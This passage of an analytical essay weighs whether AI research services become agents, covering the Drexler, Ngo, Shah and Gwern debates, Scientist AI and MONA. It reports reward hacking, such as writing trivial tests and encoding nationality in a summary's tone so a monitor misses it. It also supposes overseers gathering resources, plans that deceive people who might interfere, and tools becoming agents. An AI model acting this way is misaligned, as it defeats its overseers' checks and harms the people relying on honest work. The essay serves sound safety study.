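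Current systems pass some of this knowledge on in writing. *Mechanist* (2026) describes AI agents that investigate how models work internally and share a memory of established findings, unresolved questions and unexplored directions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents resumed from their own notes after each reset. Neither case shows that notes can convey everything an experienced researcher knows.

Ngo mainly argues that a design in which every part has a job people can describe would lose to a design without that restriction. He accepts that a very capable system might have parts, but he expects the best division into parts to be learned during training, and people may not understand it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took a similar view in his discussions of Drexler's report. He expects structured collections of services to handle the most complex tasks at any given time, and integrated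 systems to replace them on those tasks as data and computing power grow.

Drexler replied to Shah that most skills have little to do with one another. A system that is good at organic synthesis gains almost nothing from a direct link to one that reads ancient Greek, so little is lost by keeping them apart. Shah suspected that links between skills look sparse only because people can't think about many subjects at once. Choosing research directions is an awkward case for Drexler's argument because each judgement draws on several fields. But the task also has very little training data, so if Shah is right about how integration proceeds, it should be one of the last at which an integrated system outperforms separate ones.

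### Choosing what to examine

Even a service with a fixed question has to decide where to look for the answer. In *Book Review* (2019), a review of Drexler's report, Alexander asks how hard it is to separate agency from thinking. Animals direct their attention even in basic perception, and people decide which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to work on first. By 2019, AI systems had solved hard problems without making such choices in an agent-like way, and Alexander wondered whether that could continue forever.

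The models in *IdeaTaste* chose what to read, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents chose their own experiments, but each of them stopped once it had submitted its work. Choosing what to examine is therefore at least compatible with a bounded task.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern makes the stronger claim that systems choosing their own data and experiments learn better than systems that take whatever data people give them, because most data points add little to what a model has already learned. A model that can select the examples it is most uncertain about needs fewer examples overall. For some simple problems, the number needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε).

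The text-order project shows where a saving of this size could come from. Suppose switching to edited text hurts before some unknown point in training and helps after it. To find that point to the nearest 1% of training, a team could test all 100 settings. Or it could test the middle setting, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. Since 2⁷ is 128, seven runs would be enough if the results were clear. If the results were noisy, either method would require repeat runs.

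The seven-run search is much better because it chooses each experiment based on earlier results, but it is just a few lines of code that halve an interval and stop. Gwern's evidence therefore convincingly shows the value of choosing experiments, but it doesn't show that the chooser needs goals of its own. He uses "agent" very broadly, and even counts a network's selection of which part of an image to process as a kind of action.

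One of his best examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because its own games took it to positions that had never come up in human games. The improvement depended on choosing actions, but Drexler would still count AlphaGo as a service, because every game ended and the training had a fixed objective.

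Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do whatever a tool does, since it can always decline to act, and can do more when acting helps. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. More options guarantee better results only for a system that chooses well among them, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents often didn't.

### The overseer

Picking the next data point is a small part of the work the objection describes. Somebody or something must also decide which services work on which projects, and Ngo thinks this allocator, which he calls an overseer, is where Drexler's model is most likely to fail. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world to combine services for any task that comes up. If it also had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them, however limited each one was.

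Ngo's concern is partly about training. Developers usually train a system over episodes and reward it for what happens within each one. A translator's episode ends with the translation, so the translator has no incentive to influence anything later. An overseer has to carry out and monitor complicated plans, which Ngo expects would require arbitrarily long episodes.

An example shows why the length matters. Suppose a laboratory's machines produce improvements worth 2 units a month. The overseer can run the machines immediately, or spend a month obtaining more, which produces nothing that month but doubles the output afterwards.

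| Length of episode | Start work immediately | Obtain more machines first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 24 | 44 |

An overseer trained on one-month episodes would start work, while one trained on twelve-month episodes would try to get more machines. Bostrom expects almost any long-term goal to lead to subgoals such as gathering resources, and here that subgoal appears without anyone asking for it. A competent research manager might do the same. Shortening the episode removes the incentive to gather resources, but it makes the overseer worse at its job.

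Tools trained on short episodes can supply some long-range judgement. A forecasting tool trained on records of finished projects could estimate what each option would produce over twelve months, then stop. It would gain nothing from influencing the following year. A second tool could pick the option with the highest forecast. In the example, it would recommend obtaining more machines, as the long-episode overseer would.

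Ngo anticipated this kind of reply. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer itself from bounded services, and thought their real disagreement would then be whether such an overseer could compete with an undivided one.

Existing overseers are much simpler than the one Ngo describes. In *Mechanist*, an orchestrator reads the user's research objective and resource limits, runs four specialised agents one after another, and checks that they produce what they should. The British research agency ARIA describes a slightly more independent version in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026). In its system, Albert, one module suggests hypotheses with different levels of risk and another, the Director, chooses which to test next. Albert repeats the cycle until it concludes that it has discovered all the laws it was looking for.

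These designs show that developers can give the choice of experiments to a separate component with a narrow job. But a person gave *Mechanist* its topic, and Albert's task had a natural end. Neither had to divide a year's computing among unrelated projects, which is the case that worried Ngo.

### Whether the goal is in the system or the plan

The forecaster and the selector are both bounded, but together they recommend gathering resources. Shah and Dai debated whether a combination like this is any safer than an agent.

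Shah proposed dividing a long-term task between two services. A plan-maker works on a plan for an hour and returns it. A plan-executor takes an unfinished plan, carries out the next step and stops. Each could be a service in Drexler's sense, and together they could do almost anything. Shah initially claimed that the pair would not develop subgoals such as preserving itself or acquiring resources, because neither service has long-term goals.

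Dai asked what would happen if somebody requested a plan to cure cancer. The plan-maker works for only an hour, but the plan it returns could cover decades and might include deceiving anyone likely to interfere. A person who reviewed the plan could reject it, but somebody who wanted results quickly might remove this review and send plans straight to the executor.

Shah conceded that his claim had been wrong. The dangerous subgoals could still exist, but they would be "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service that wrote it. He felt this made the problem easier, but admitted he couldn't fully explain why.

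Shah's best reason was that the laboratory could inspect a plan, or compare it with a model of what people would approve of, before anything happened. An opaque agent wouldn't present its plans for inspection, and it might resist attempts to change its goal. Shah also argued that the pair has no long-term goal of its own, since its aim depends on what somebody asks the plan-maker to do. A request for a different plan therefore wouldn't conflict with any goal the plan-maker already had.

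This is an advantage, but its size depends on the reviewer and on how the plan-maker searches. Suppose the reviewer approves every harmless plan and catches 95% of harmful ones. If 1% of submitted plans are harmful, about one approved plan in 2,000 is harmful, and there is about a 5% chance that 100 approved plans include at least one harmful plan. A plan-maker that searches hard for high-scoring plans may find more harmful ones, because breaking rules often gives it more ways to score well. If half of its plans are harmful, about one approved plan in 21 is harmful, and 100 approved plans will almost certainly include at least one.

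The step-by-step executor adds some protection, because somebody can stop it between steps. It would protect less if an early step let the plan continue without the executor, for example by starting another program. Separating the planner from the executor is therefore safer than combining them only if something independent checks each plan before the executor runs it. Without that check, a long-term goal in the plan will have much the same effect as one in an agent.

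### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, described one plan that a reviewer should look for. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines a tool that must find the best plan for achieving some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing its owner has. He argues that for almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

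The plan needn't be so explicit. It might involve copying the tool's software into an agent, or getting people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong regards as an indirect way of making it an agent. A laboratory could turn a tool into an agent in this second way without any scheming by the tool. For example, a ranker is directing a laboratory's research if the laboratory consults it every Monday and always runs the project it ranks first.

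Armstrong overstates his argument when he writes that the tool would be "motivated" to become an agent, because a tool can recommend something without having any stake in whether people do it. A consultant's report can recommend hiring a full-time manager, and the client can still decline. The argument does show that a good planner could recommend building an agent even if nobody trained it to want anything.

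How likely this is depends on what the tool can return. A ranker that orders a fixed list of 100 ideas can't recommend that it be made an agent unless that is one of the ideas, but a planner that writes in plain English can recommend anything. The tool may also be a poor choice of agent, since the laboratory could already have a better one.

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that people can tell a tool to do something finite and then stop. The commenter argued that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create an agent that makes paperclips forever, because that would break the instruction. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan that involves turning the tool into an agent, and then stop. The plan could still have effects after the tool stopped.

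Another participant gave a more ordinary example. A machine has one module for each of two kinds of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first kind as cheaply as possible, so it sells the other module online. The machine finishes the task on time, but the next day its owner discovers that it can no longer solve problems of the second kind. A service that improves AI could do similar damage, for instance by deleting old experiment logs to make room for its own.

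### A system designed to have no goals

A system that could choose good experiments without having goals would be a counterexample to the idea that research requires an agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. The nonprofit LawZero, which develops the idea, starts from the principle that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome over another.

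In the proposed research cycle, the predictor assigns probabilities to competing theories. A second network estimates how much each possible experiment would reveal about which theory is right. A generator then learns to suggest the more informative experiments more often. The predictor also screens the suggestions for danger or ethical problems. New data then update the probabilities.

The measure of how much an experiment reveals is its expected information gain. If Y is the result and T is the true theory, the gain is

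information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(T) H(Y | T)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain result. An experiment scores well if its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for anyone who knew the right theory.

In the text-order project, edited text might help because the model saw it recently, or because the training adjustments are small near the end. Suppose the team considers the two explanations equally likely. If an improvement is 90% likely under both, repeating the original comparison would provide no information about which is right. For the pair of runs at a constant learning rate, suppose an improvement is 90% likely if recency is the cause and 10% likely if small adjustments are. The information gain is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so the formula selects these runs, as a careful researcher would.

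So a system without goals can, in principle, choose informative experiments. The generator's score depends on probabilities calculated in advance, so the generator can't raise its score by influencing what the laboratory does later. In this respect, it resembles a ranker trained on a fixed record.

But somebody still has to decide which theories are worth telling apart. It's also a fifty-fifty question whether the thousandth document in the training text has an even number of words. Counting them would yield a full bit, almost twice as much as the learning-rate experiment, but nobody would want to spend a research budget on it. Information gain is a good measure of tactical taste, but it doesn't measure strategic taste, and it ignores cost unless somebody adds it.

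A generator that scores one experiment at a time can also be short-sighted. Suppose the team's test of science questions is so unreliable that each theory predicts the result correctly only 60% of the time. The learning-rate experiment would then yield only 0.03 bits of information. Building a better test would raise that to 0.53 bits, but because building it yields no information by itself, the generator would keep repeating the weak experiment instead. Scoring sequences of experiments would fix this, but it brings back the long-range planning that the critics say is necessary.

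Later work has focused on whether the predictor is safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, warns that training a system to bring about outcomes can give it goals that nobody specified. The predictor is instead trained to give accurate probabilities. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm when used with safeguards. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare at the start of training and that training does not directly reward them.

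The conclusion depends on those assumptions. If a predictor had a one in ten chance of underestimating harm on each of ten related questions, and its mistakes were independent, it would underestimate harm on all ten only once in ten billion times. If one misunderstanding caused all ten mistakes, it would do so one time in ten. The proof is most useful for identifying what researchers need to check, which is whether dangerous patterns are as rare as it assumes. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, is more pessimistic, predicting that the approach will run into the same alignment failures as agents.

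A system that contains a perfectly honest predictor could still be an agent. *Safety from Honesty* acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which an agent might propose installing a software update and the predictor would forecast the consequences. Similarly, if a laboratory connects the experiment generator to machines that run every suggestion, the combined system acts repeatedly to gain knowledge. Scientist AI is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that choosing experiments takes a component with goals, but it doesn't show that a system built from such components can't be an agent.

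### What follows under each meaning of "agent"

People disagree about whether a service for improving AI is an agent largely because they use the word "agent" in different senses. The claim is nearly trivial in one sense and unproven in another.

| What "agent" means | Would a service for improving AI be one? | What this means for Drexler's model |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses what data or experiments to examine | Yes, if it designs its own research | Very little, since the seven-run search is also an agent |
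| It selects and carries out actions over time to bring about an outcome | Yes, if the laboratory runs its choices | Little, since Drexler allows agents with bounded tasks |
| It consistently pursues one long-term goal | Not necessarily | The premises don't establish this |
| It can pursue open-ended goals across most domains and over long periods | Yes, if its task has no end and it controls the other services | The objection succeeds |

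Drexler's main defence is that a system made of rational agents need not itself behave like a rational agent with consistent goals. Suppose three rankers vote on text order, long documents and data filtering. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers long documents, then filtering, then text order. The third prefers filtering, then text order, then long documents. Text order beats long documents, long documents beat filtering, and filtering beats text order, each by two votes to one, so the group has no consistent favourite even though each ranker does.

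The defence is sound but offers limited protection. All three rankers might still agree that the laboratory needs more machines, because more machines would help with any of the projects. More generally, a group can agree to gather resources even when its members have different final goals. The laboratory also has to spend its budget on something, so it will need a rule or an allocator to break the tie. A single allocator would restore some of the consistency that the vote lacked.

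Ngo argues that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of a human brain would be one, and a person would be a collection of services. Drexler's model avoids this only because each service does a specific task that people know about. So the number of parts matters much less than whether people can see and change what passes between them.

Drexler accepts more of this argument than his critics sometimes suggest. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that some tightly connected research systems might start to behave like dangerous agents without anyone intending it. But he denies that automating research requires building such a system.

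He seems to be right about that on the evidence so far. The task of improving AI doesn't determine whether a laboratory builds a general agent, because two laboratories with identical tools could use them differently. One gives its allocator a list of projects, a fixed budget and three months, after which the allocator stops and somebody has to write a new assignment. The other tells its allocator to keep improving AI, lets it set its own projects and budget, and carries out every decision automatically. Only the second laboratory has built something very close to a general agent, even if none of its components runs for more than a minute. The first laboratory's allocator may choose directions just as well during its three months.

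### Powerful services and weak ones

The remaining question is whether the bounded arrangement can be both safe and good enough to compete. Ngo sums up his objections to Drexler as a dilemma. Each service becomes harder to make safe as it becomes more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

This is a trade-off, which can have an acceptable middle. Drexler's approach works if the services that a laboratory knows how to make safe are powerful enough to combine into a competitive system. Safety research raises the level of power that can be made safe, and better unified agents raise the level needed to compete, so the approach could work for some years and then fail, or fail at first and work later. Ngo gives reasons to expect a wide gap between the two levels but doesn't measure either.

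The dilemma also treats power as a single quantity, but a translator's superhuman knowledge of chemistry is a different kind of power from a program's control of a laboratory's budget. Broad knowledge can make a harmful plan more effective, but the ability to carry out that plan comes mostly from permissions and time. A laboratory can therefore use a very knowledgeable model to rank projects while giving it no access to the machines. Restricting access helps less with an allocator, because its job is to control resources.

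Language models have changed both sides of the trade-off since 2019. Ngo expected that if many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to unify them in one system that could learn new tasks quickly. That has largely happened, and services are now much easier to combine because they can exchange plain English. But giving a service a narrow job no longer makes it weak, so laboratories have to rely more on the limits they set around the model.

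Unified agents haven't yet shown the advantage in choosing research directions that Ngo predicted. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study controlled their projects from beginning to end and still abandoned good ideas too early. Nobody gave the same questions to a collection of bounded tools, so the result doesn't show that tools would have done better.

Wang and colleagues found that records of earlier experiments can matter more than a stronger model, which suggests that supplying such records could make a service more useful without making it more powerful. The records improved the forecasts but gave the models no new ability to act. This worked for changes to existing training recipes, where the laboratory had many similar experiments to learn from. A new research direction has few relevant records, so a laboratory would have to rely more on the model's general ability, and Ngo's dilemma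 is hardest to avoid in that case.

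## Leaving the choice of direction to people

A laboratory can avoid much of this dilemma by never delegating the choice of research direction to AI. Bounded tools propose and rank directions, a person chooses one, and other tools carry out the work. No AI system then combines broad judgement with control of the budget. This is the main argument for bounded tools, and it fails if competition leads the laboratory to remove the person or leads the person to approve whatever the tools recommend.

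### Why strategy can wait for a person

Drexler expects machines to take over tactical decisions, where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. He thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, because a strategy guides action over a long period. Slow planning can still allow for fast action. For example, American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for a swift counterstrike.

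Drexler adds that a system capable of excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. This must be true in a narrow sense, because the system can always put its own first choice on the list. Under time pressure, he says, a leader could scan the menu and make a "quick, gut choice". But a gut choice is safe only if the options are about equally good, and in that case the person adds little by choosing. People can contribute most when the options are good in different ways, such as when one project would make models cheaper and another would make them more truthful.

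Drexler also expects senior people to want to keep their authority, because handing over increasingly high-level decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits unless they are very confident that an AI system shares their preferences. He acknowledges that more powerful people may remove a leader they no longer trust. Investors might do that to a research director whose laboratory had fallen behind a faster rival, so competition could still push directors to hand over decisions.

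Research directions fit Drexler's description of strategy only while experiments are slow. Three months of work on text order leaves plenty of time to think about what comes next. Tools that worked fifty times faster would finish it in less than two days.

### The economic case for removing people

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that the pressure to remove people never goes away. He relies on Amdahl's law, a computing rule that the slowest remaining step limits how much a process can speed up. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, improving the software can never make the system more than twice as fast. He also thinks customers want results more than advice; a driver, for example, asks for directions only because the car can't yet make the trip alone.

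Trading is one of Drexler's own examples of a tactical decision, so he could accept that case. Chess is harder for him to dismiss, because human players fell behind on quality as well as speed. According to Gwern, in "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among the program's suggestions, which is the role Drexler has in mind for leaders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

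However, people in advanced chess kept the job of preparing openings and looking for new ones before the game, which is the closest thing in chess to choosing a research direction. Chess also has an agreed way to tell who won, so players could see when their own choices lost them games. A research director would have a much harder time noticing that they had chosen a bad direction.

Gwern also worries that people will lose the ability to check a tool's choices. Drivers who always follow satellite navigation stop learning the roads. A director who has approved a ranker's first choice for two years may no longer be able to tell when the ranker is wrong.

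### Whether the person is still deciding

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argues that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate tools would then merge into one system that decides and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

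Shah replied that he expected people to remain in charge of nearly all important decisions for a long time, because people are averse to risk. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps. He almost always follows its route, but he checks that it isn't sending him down a closed road. He thought a person who only had to check that an AI's advice made sense wouldn't slow a company much, even against rivals with AI executives, because the AI would already have done most of the thinking.

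Ngo answered that a person in this position isn't meaningfully in the loop. The AI would be doing what chief executives do now, and the people would be like a board of directors, ready to stop it. Shah pointed out that people have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with what they might have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

Their disagreement is partly about what it means to improve on advice. A director may forecast results no better than the ranker and still be the right person to decide which results are worth having. Baig and colleagues' researchers sometimes disagreed about value, which no forecast can settle. Ngo's example leaves little room for this kind of judgement because shareholder value is already the measure of success. The same would be true of a laboratory that judged every direction by revenue or benchmark results.

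A laboratory could check whether its director is still deciding. The director would write down a choice before seeing the ranking, then make the final choice after seeing it. If the final choice always matches the top-ranked option, even when the first choice was different, the director is just following the ranking.

### How much delay a person adds

Shah's claim that checking need not slow the work much depends on how fast everything else is. Suppose a cycle of research takes 10 days of execution, after which a person spends 1 day choosing what to do next. If tools make execution s times faster and the choice takes h days, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

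11 / (10/s + h)

If execution is 50 times faster and the choice still takes a full day, the cycle takes 1.2 days, which is about 9 times faster than before. Even if execution took no time, a full day for the choice would limit the cycle to being 11 times faster. If a ranked shortlist cuts the choice to a quarter of a day, the cycle with 50 times faster execution is about 24 times faster than before.

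| Speed-up in execution | Person takes a day | Person takes a quarter of a day | Choice takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.07 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 5.5 | 8.8 | 11 |
| 50 times | 9.2 | 24 | 55 |
| 500 times | 10.8 | 41 | 550 |

Shah is therefore right when execution is slow, since removing the person from the original cycle makes it only 10% faster. When execution is 50 times faster, a rival with no person in the loop completes more than twice as many cycles as a laboratory that uses a shortlist. When it is 500 times faster, the rival completes more than 13 times as many. At 50 times, the laboratory still makes more progress if its person's choices make each cycle worth more than 2.25 times as much as one of the rival's.

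The table probably overstates the pressure in AI research, because large training runs take time however quickly a tool writes the code. Suppose three of the ten days are training runs that nobody can shorten, and tools make the other seven days of work 50 times faster. The cycle then takes about 4.1 days if a person spends a full day choosing the direction and 3.1 days without that step, so removing the person makes the cycle about a third faster.

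A person could also choose less often. If they spend one day choosing for every 100 days of execution, making execution 50 times faster makes the whole process about 34 times faster, even without a shortlist. But the tools then make more of the decisions in between, including some that may turn out to be about direction.

Running projects in parallel helps less when execution is fast. In the original cycle, one person could make the decisions for 11 projects by moving from one to the next. When execution takes a fifth of a day, the same person can keep up with only about one. A laboratory could hire more people to choose directions, but people with good research taste are scarce, and each project would still have to wait for its own decision.

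### What a shortlist leaves out

A shortlist saves time by hiding most of the options. Under the normal model used earlier for rankers, the person choosing loses little. If a ranker with 64% accuracy cuts 100 ideas to ten, a person with perfect judgement still gets about 86% of the gain they would get by reading all 100.

The loss is much larger if one idea is worth more than all the rest. In the same model, the shortlist includes the best idea only about 41% of the time, and otherwise the person never sees it. A ranker with 77% accuracy would include the best idea about 80% of the time.

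Because people's preferences are uncertain, Drexler instead suggests that the system use Pareto criteria, dropping an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A cheap project with a modest benefit would stay on the list beside an expensive one with a large benefit, and the person would make the trade-off. How much this shortens the list depends on the number of criteria. If scores on different criteria are unrelated, an average of about 5 out of 100 options remain with two criteria, 14 with three and 28 with four. Comparing options on cost, benefit and risk would therefore leave a list short enough to read in a morning, though errors in the scores could still remove a good idea.

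The description of each option matters too. Gwern relays Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out an important drawback or present a plan in the most attractive light. Drexler replies that developers needn't train advisers to get their advice accepted, but he grants that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

One easy precaution is to add two randomly chosen rejects, unmarked, to every shortlist. Reading a rejected idea takes minutes, whereas running one may take months. If the person often prefers the rejects, the ranker is probably discarding ideas the laboratory wants. The person would also get some practice at judging ideas the ranker hasn't already selected.

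### Training a system on approval of each step

A laboratory could put human judgement into the training of a system instead of asking for it at every decision. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. They want to prevent reward hacking, especially hacks that take several steps to set up. Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want.

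Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose its first action for the sake of all the rewards that follow:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgement about the action itself:

r₁ + A₁

Here A₁ is the approver's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. The approver can be a person or another model. Later rewards don't count in training, so any foresight has to come from the approver. An allocator trained on twelve months of results might learn to gather machines before doing any research. Under MONA, training would encourage this only if the approver thought it was a good idea.

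In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but wasn't instructed to check that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so trivial code could pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The version trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and wrote better code.

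In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

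A third experiment used a simple grid game in which the player should push one block into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. Players trained to look far ahead learned to block the camera with one block and score twice, but the MONA player didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the MONA player needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, though they could still find one that worked without leading it to cheat.

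These demonstrations are small. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan (2025) in an interview that the team had hoped for realistic ones but hadn't achieved them. Filan asked why MONA avoided easy tests in the programming experiment if easy tests were just as correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably rewarded thoroughness slightly as well as correctness, and said the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step. The programmer sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answers, which the team discouraged by penalising long programs.

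### The approver's taste as the limit

For research, Lindner suggests that developers could let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. He would make each step as long as possible without letting the agent do serious harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. The approver can take its time because approval happens during training. The finished system could then choose steps without waiting for a person, which avoids the delay in the table.

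The system could also do better than its approver. Lindner finds research proposals much easier to judge than to write, and often approves of student ideas he wouldn't have had himself. In the normal model, if an approver with 64% accuracy could think of only ten ideas, a system that found the approver's favourite among 1,000 would roughly double the gain without improving anyone's judgement.

But the system inherits the approver's mistakes. If the approver thinks text order is a waste of time, training will steer the system away from it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a surprising success could correct the mistake if the system tried text order often enough to have one. MONA, by design, keeps results out of the approval. People acquire research taste mainly from results, so MONA gains safety by removing the most direct way for a system to develop better taste than its approver.

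Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised the world's best Go players and turned out to be brilliant. They think a system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure, because experts took the move seriously once they saw it. He says some new openings found by AI made sense to people only after they had played about ten moves further. A new research direction may be more like those openings, since its first few experiments can look pointless to anyone who hasn't worked out where they lead.

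Giving the approver a forecasting tool could improve its decisions, but would bring back some of the danger. Suppose an agent proposes a set of edited text that happens to contain questions from the science test. A good forecaster would predict a large gain, and an approver who saw only the forecast would approve the proposal. Filan thinks the worst case is an approver with intermediate foresight, who can predict a high score but can't see that the means are bad. His example is an action that starts another optimiser, when the approver can check the optimiser's goal but not how it will reach it. AI researchers routinely take this kind of action when they start an automated search.

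Farquhar and colleagues saw a version of this in the loan experiment. When they based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden use of nationality came back. They recommend that the approver judge whether a step seems useful, without watching what the agent does next. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could monitor well enough without it.

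### Which prediction about competition has held up

Gwern expects competition to favour agents, while Drexler expects people to keep the strategic decisions. The investor Peter McCluskey tried to reconcile the two views by imagining that he founded a pizza company and gave up control in stages as he ran out of attention. He could dictate every recipe to a few hundred employees, but he would have to let thousands decide for themselves how to balance taste against health, though he could still limit spending on long-term development. To build a larger business empire, he would invest in many companies and reward the profitable ones, without trying very hard to predict what they spent on research. This last arrangement breaks the limits Drexler wants.

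McCluskey doesn't think every competitive task needs a broad agent. A trading system can learn before it is switched on, with people helping to set the strategy, and then react only to patterns in prices. He also doubts that anyone should want the money-making machine Gwern imagines, because an AI choosing one might not distinguish a sound investment from a fraud like Bernie Madoff's. If the leading developers are reasonably responsible, he expects AI services to reach human level a few months to a decade before general AI systems acquire broad goals.

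By September 2026, Gwern's prediction had held up well for carrying out research, since Anthropic and OpenAI were using systems that did much of the work themselves. Drexler's and Shah's predictions had held up for choosing directions, since both companies said that people still set the goals or priorities. McCluskey expected capable services to arrive before agents with broad goals, which also fits.

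However, the evidence for Drexler and Shah is weaker than it looks, because the competition they were arguing about has barely begun. Anthropic says its researchers are still better than its models at choosing which problems matter, so keeping them in charge makes the choices both better and safer. Ngo's argument applies once researchers lose that advantage. Even then, a laboratory might keep its director for a while, since chess players stayed useful for years after computers could beat them.

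Laboratories may lose control of their research directions before that point if they run short of attention, as McCluskey's founder did. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue. A director with 200 proposals to read by Friday could easily start approving whatever is at the top of each list, even if the company never decides to let a machine choose.
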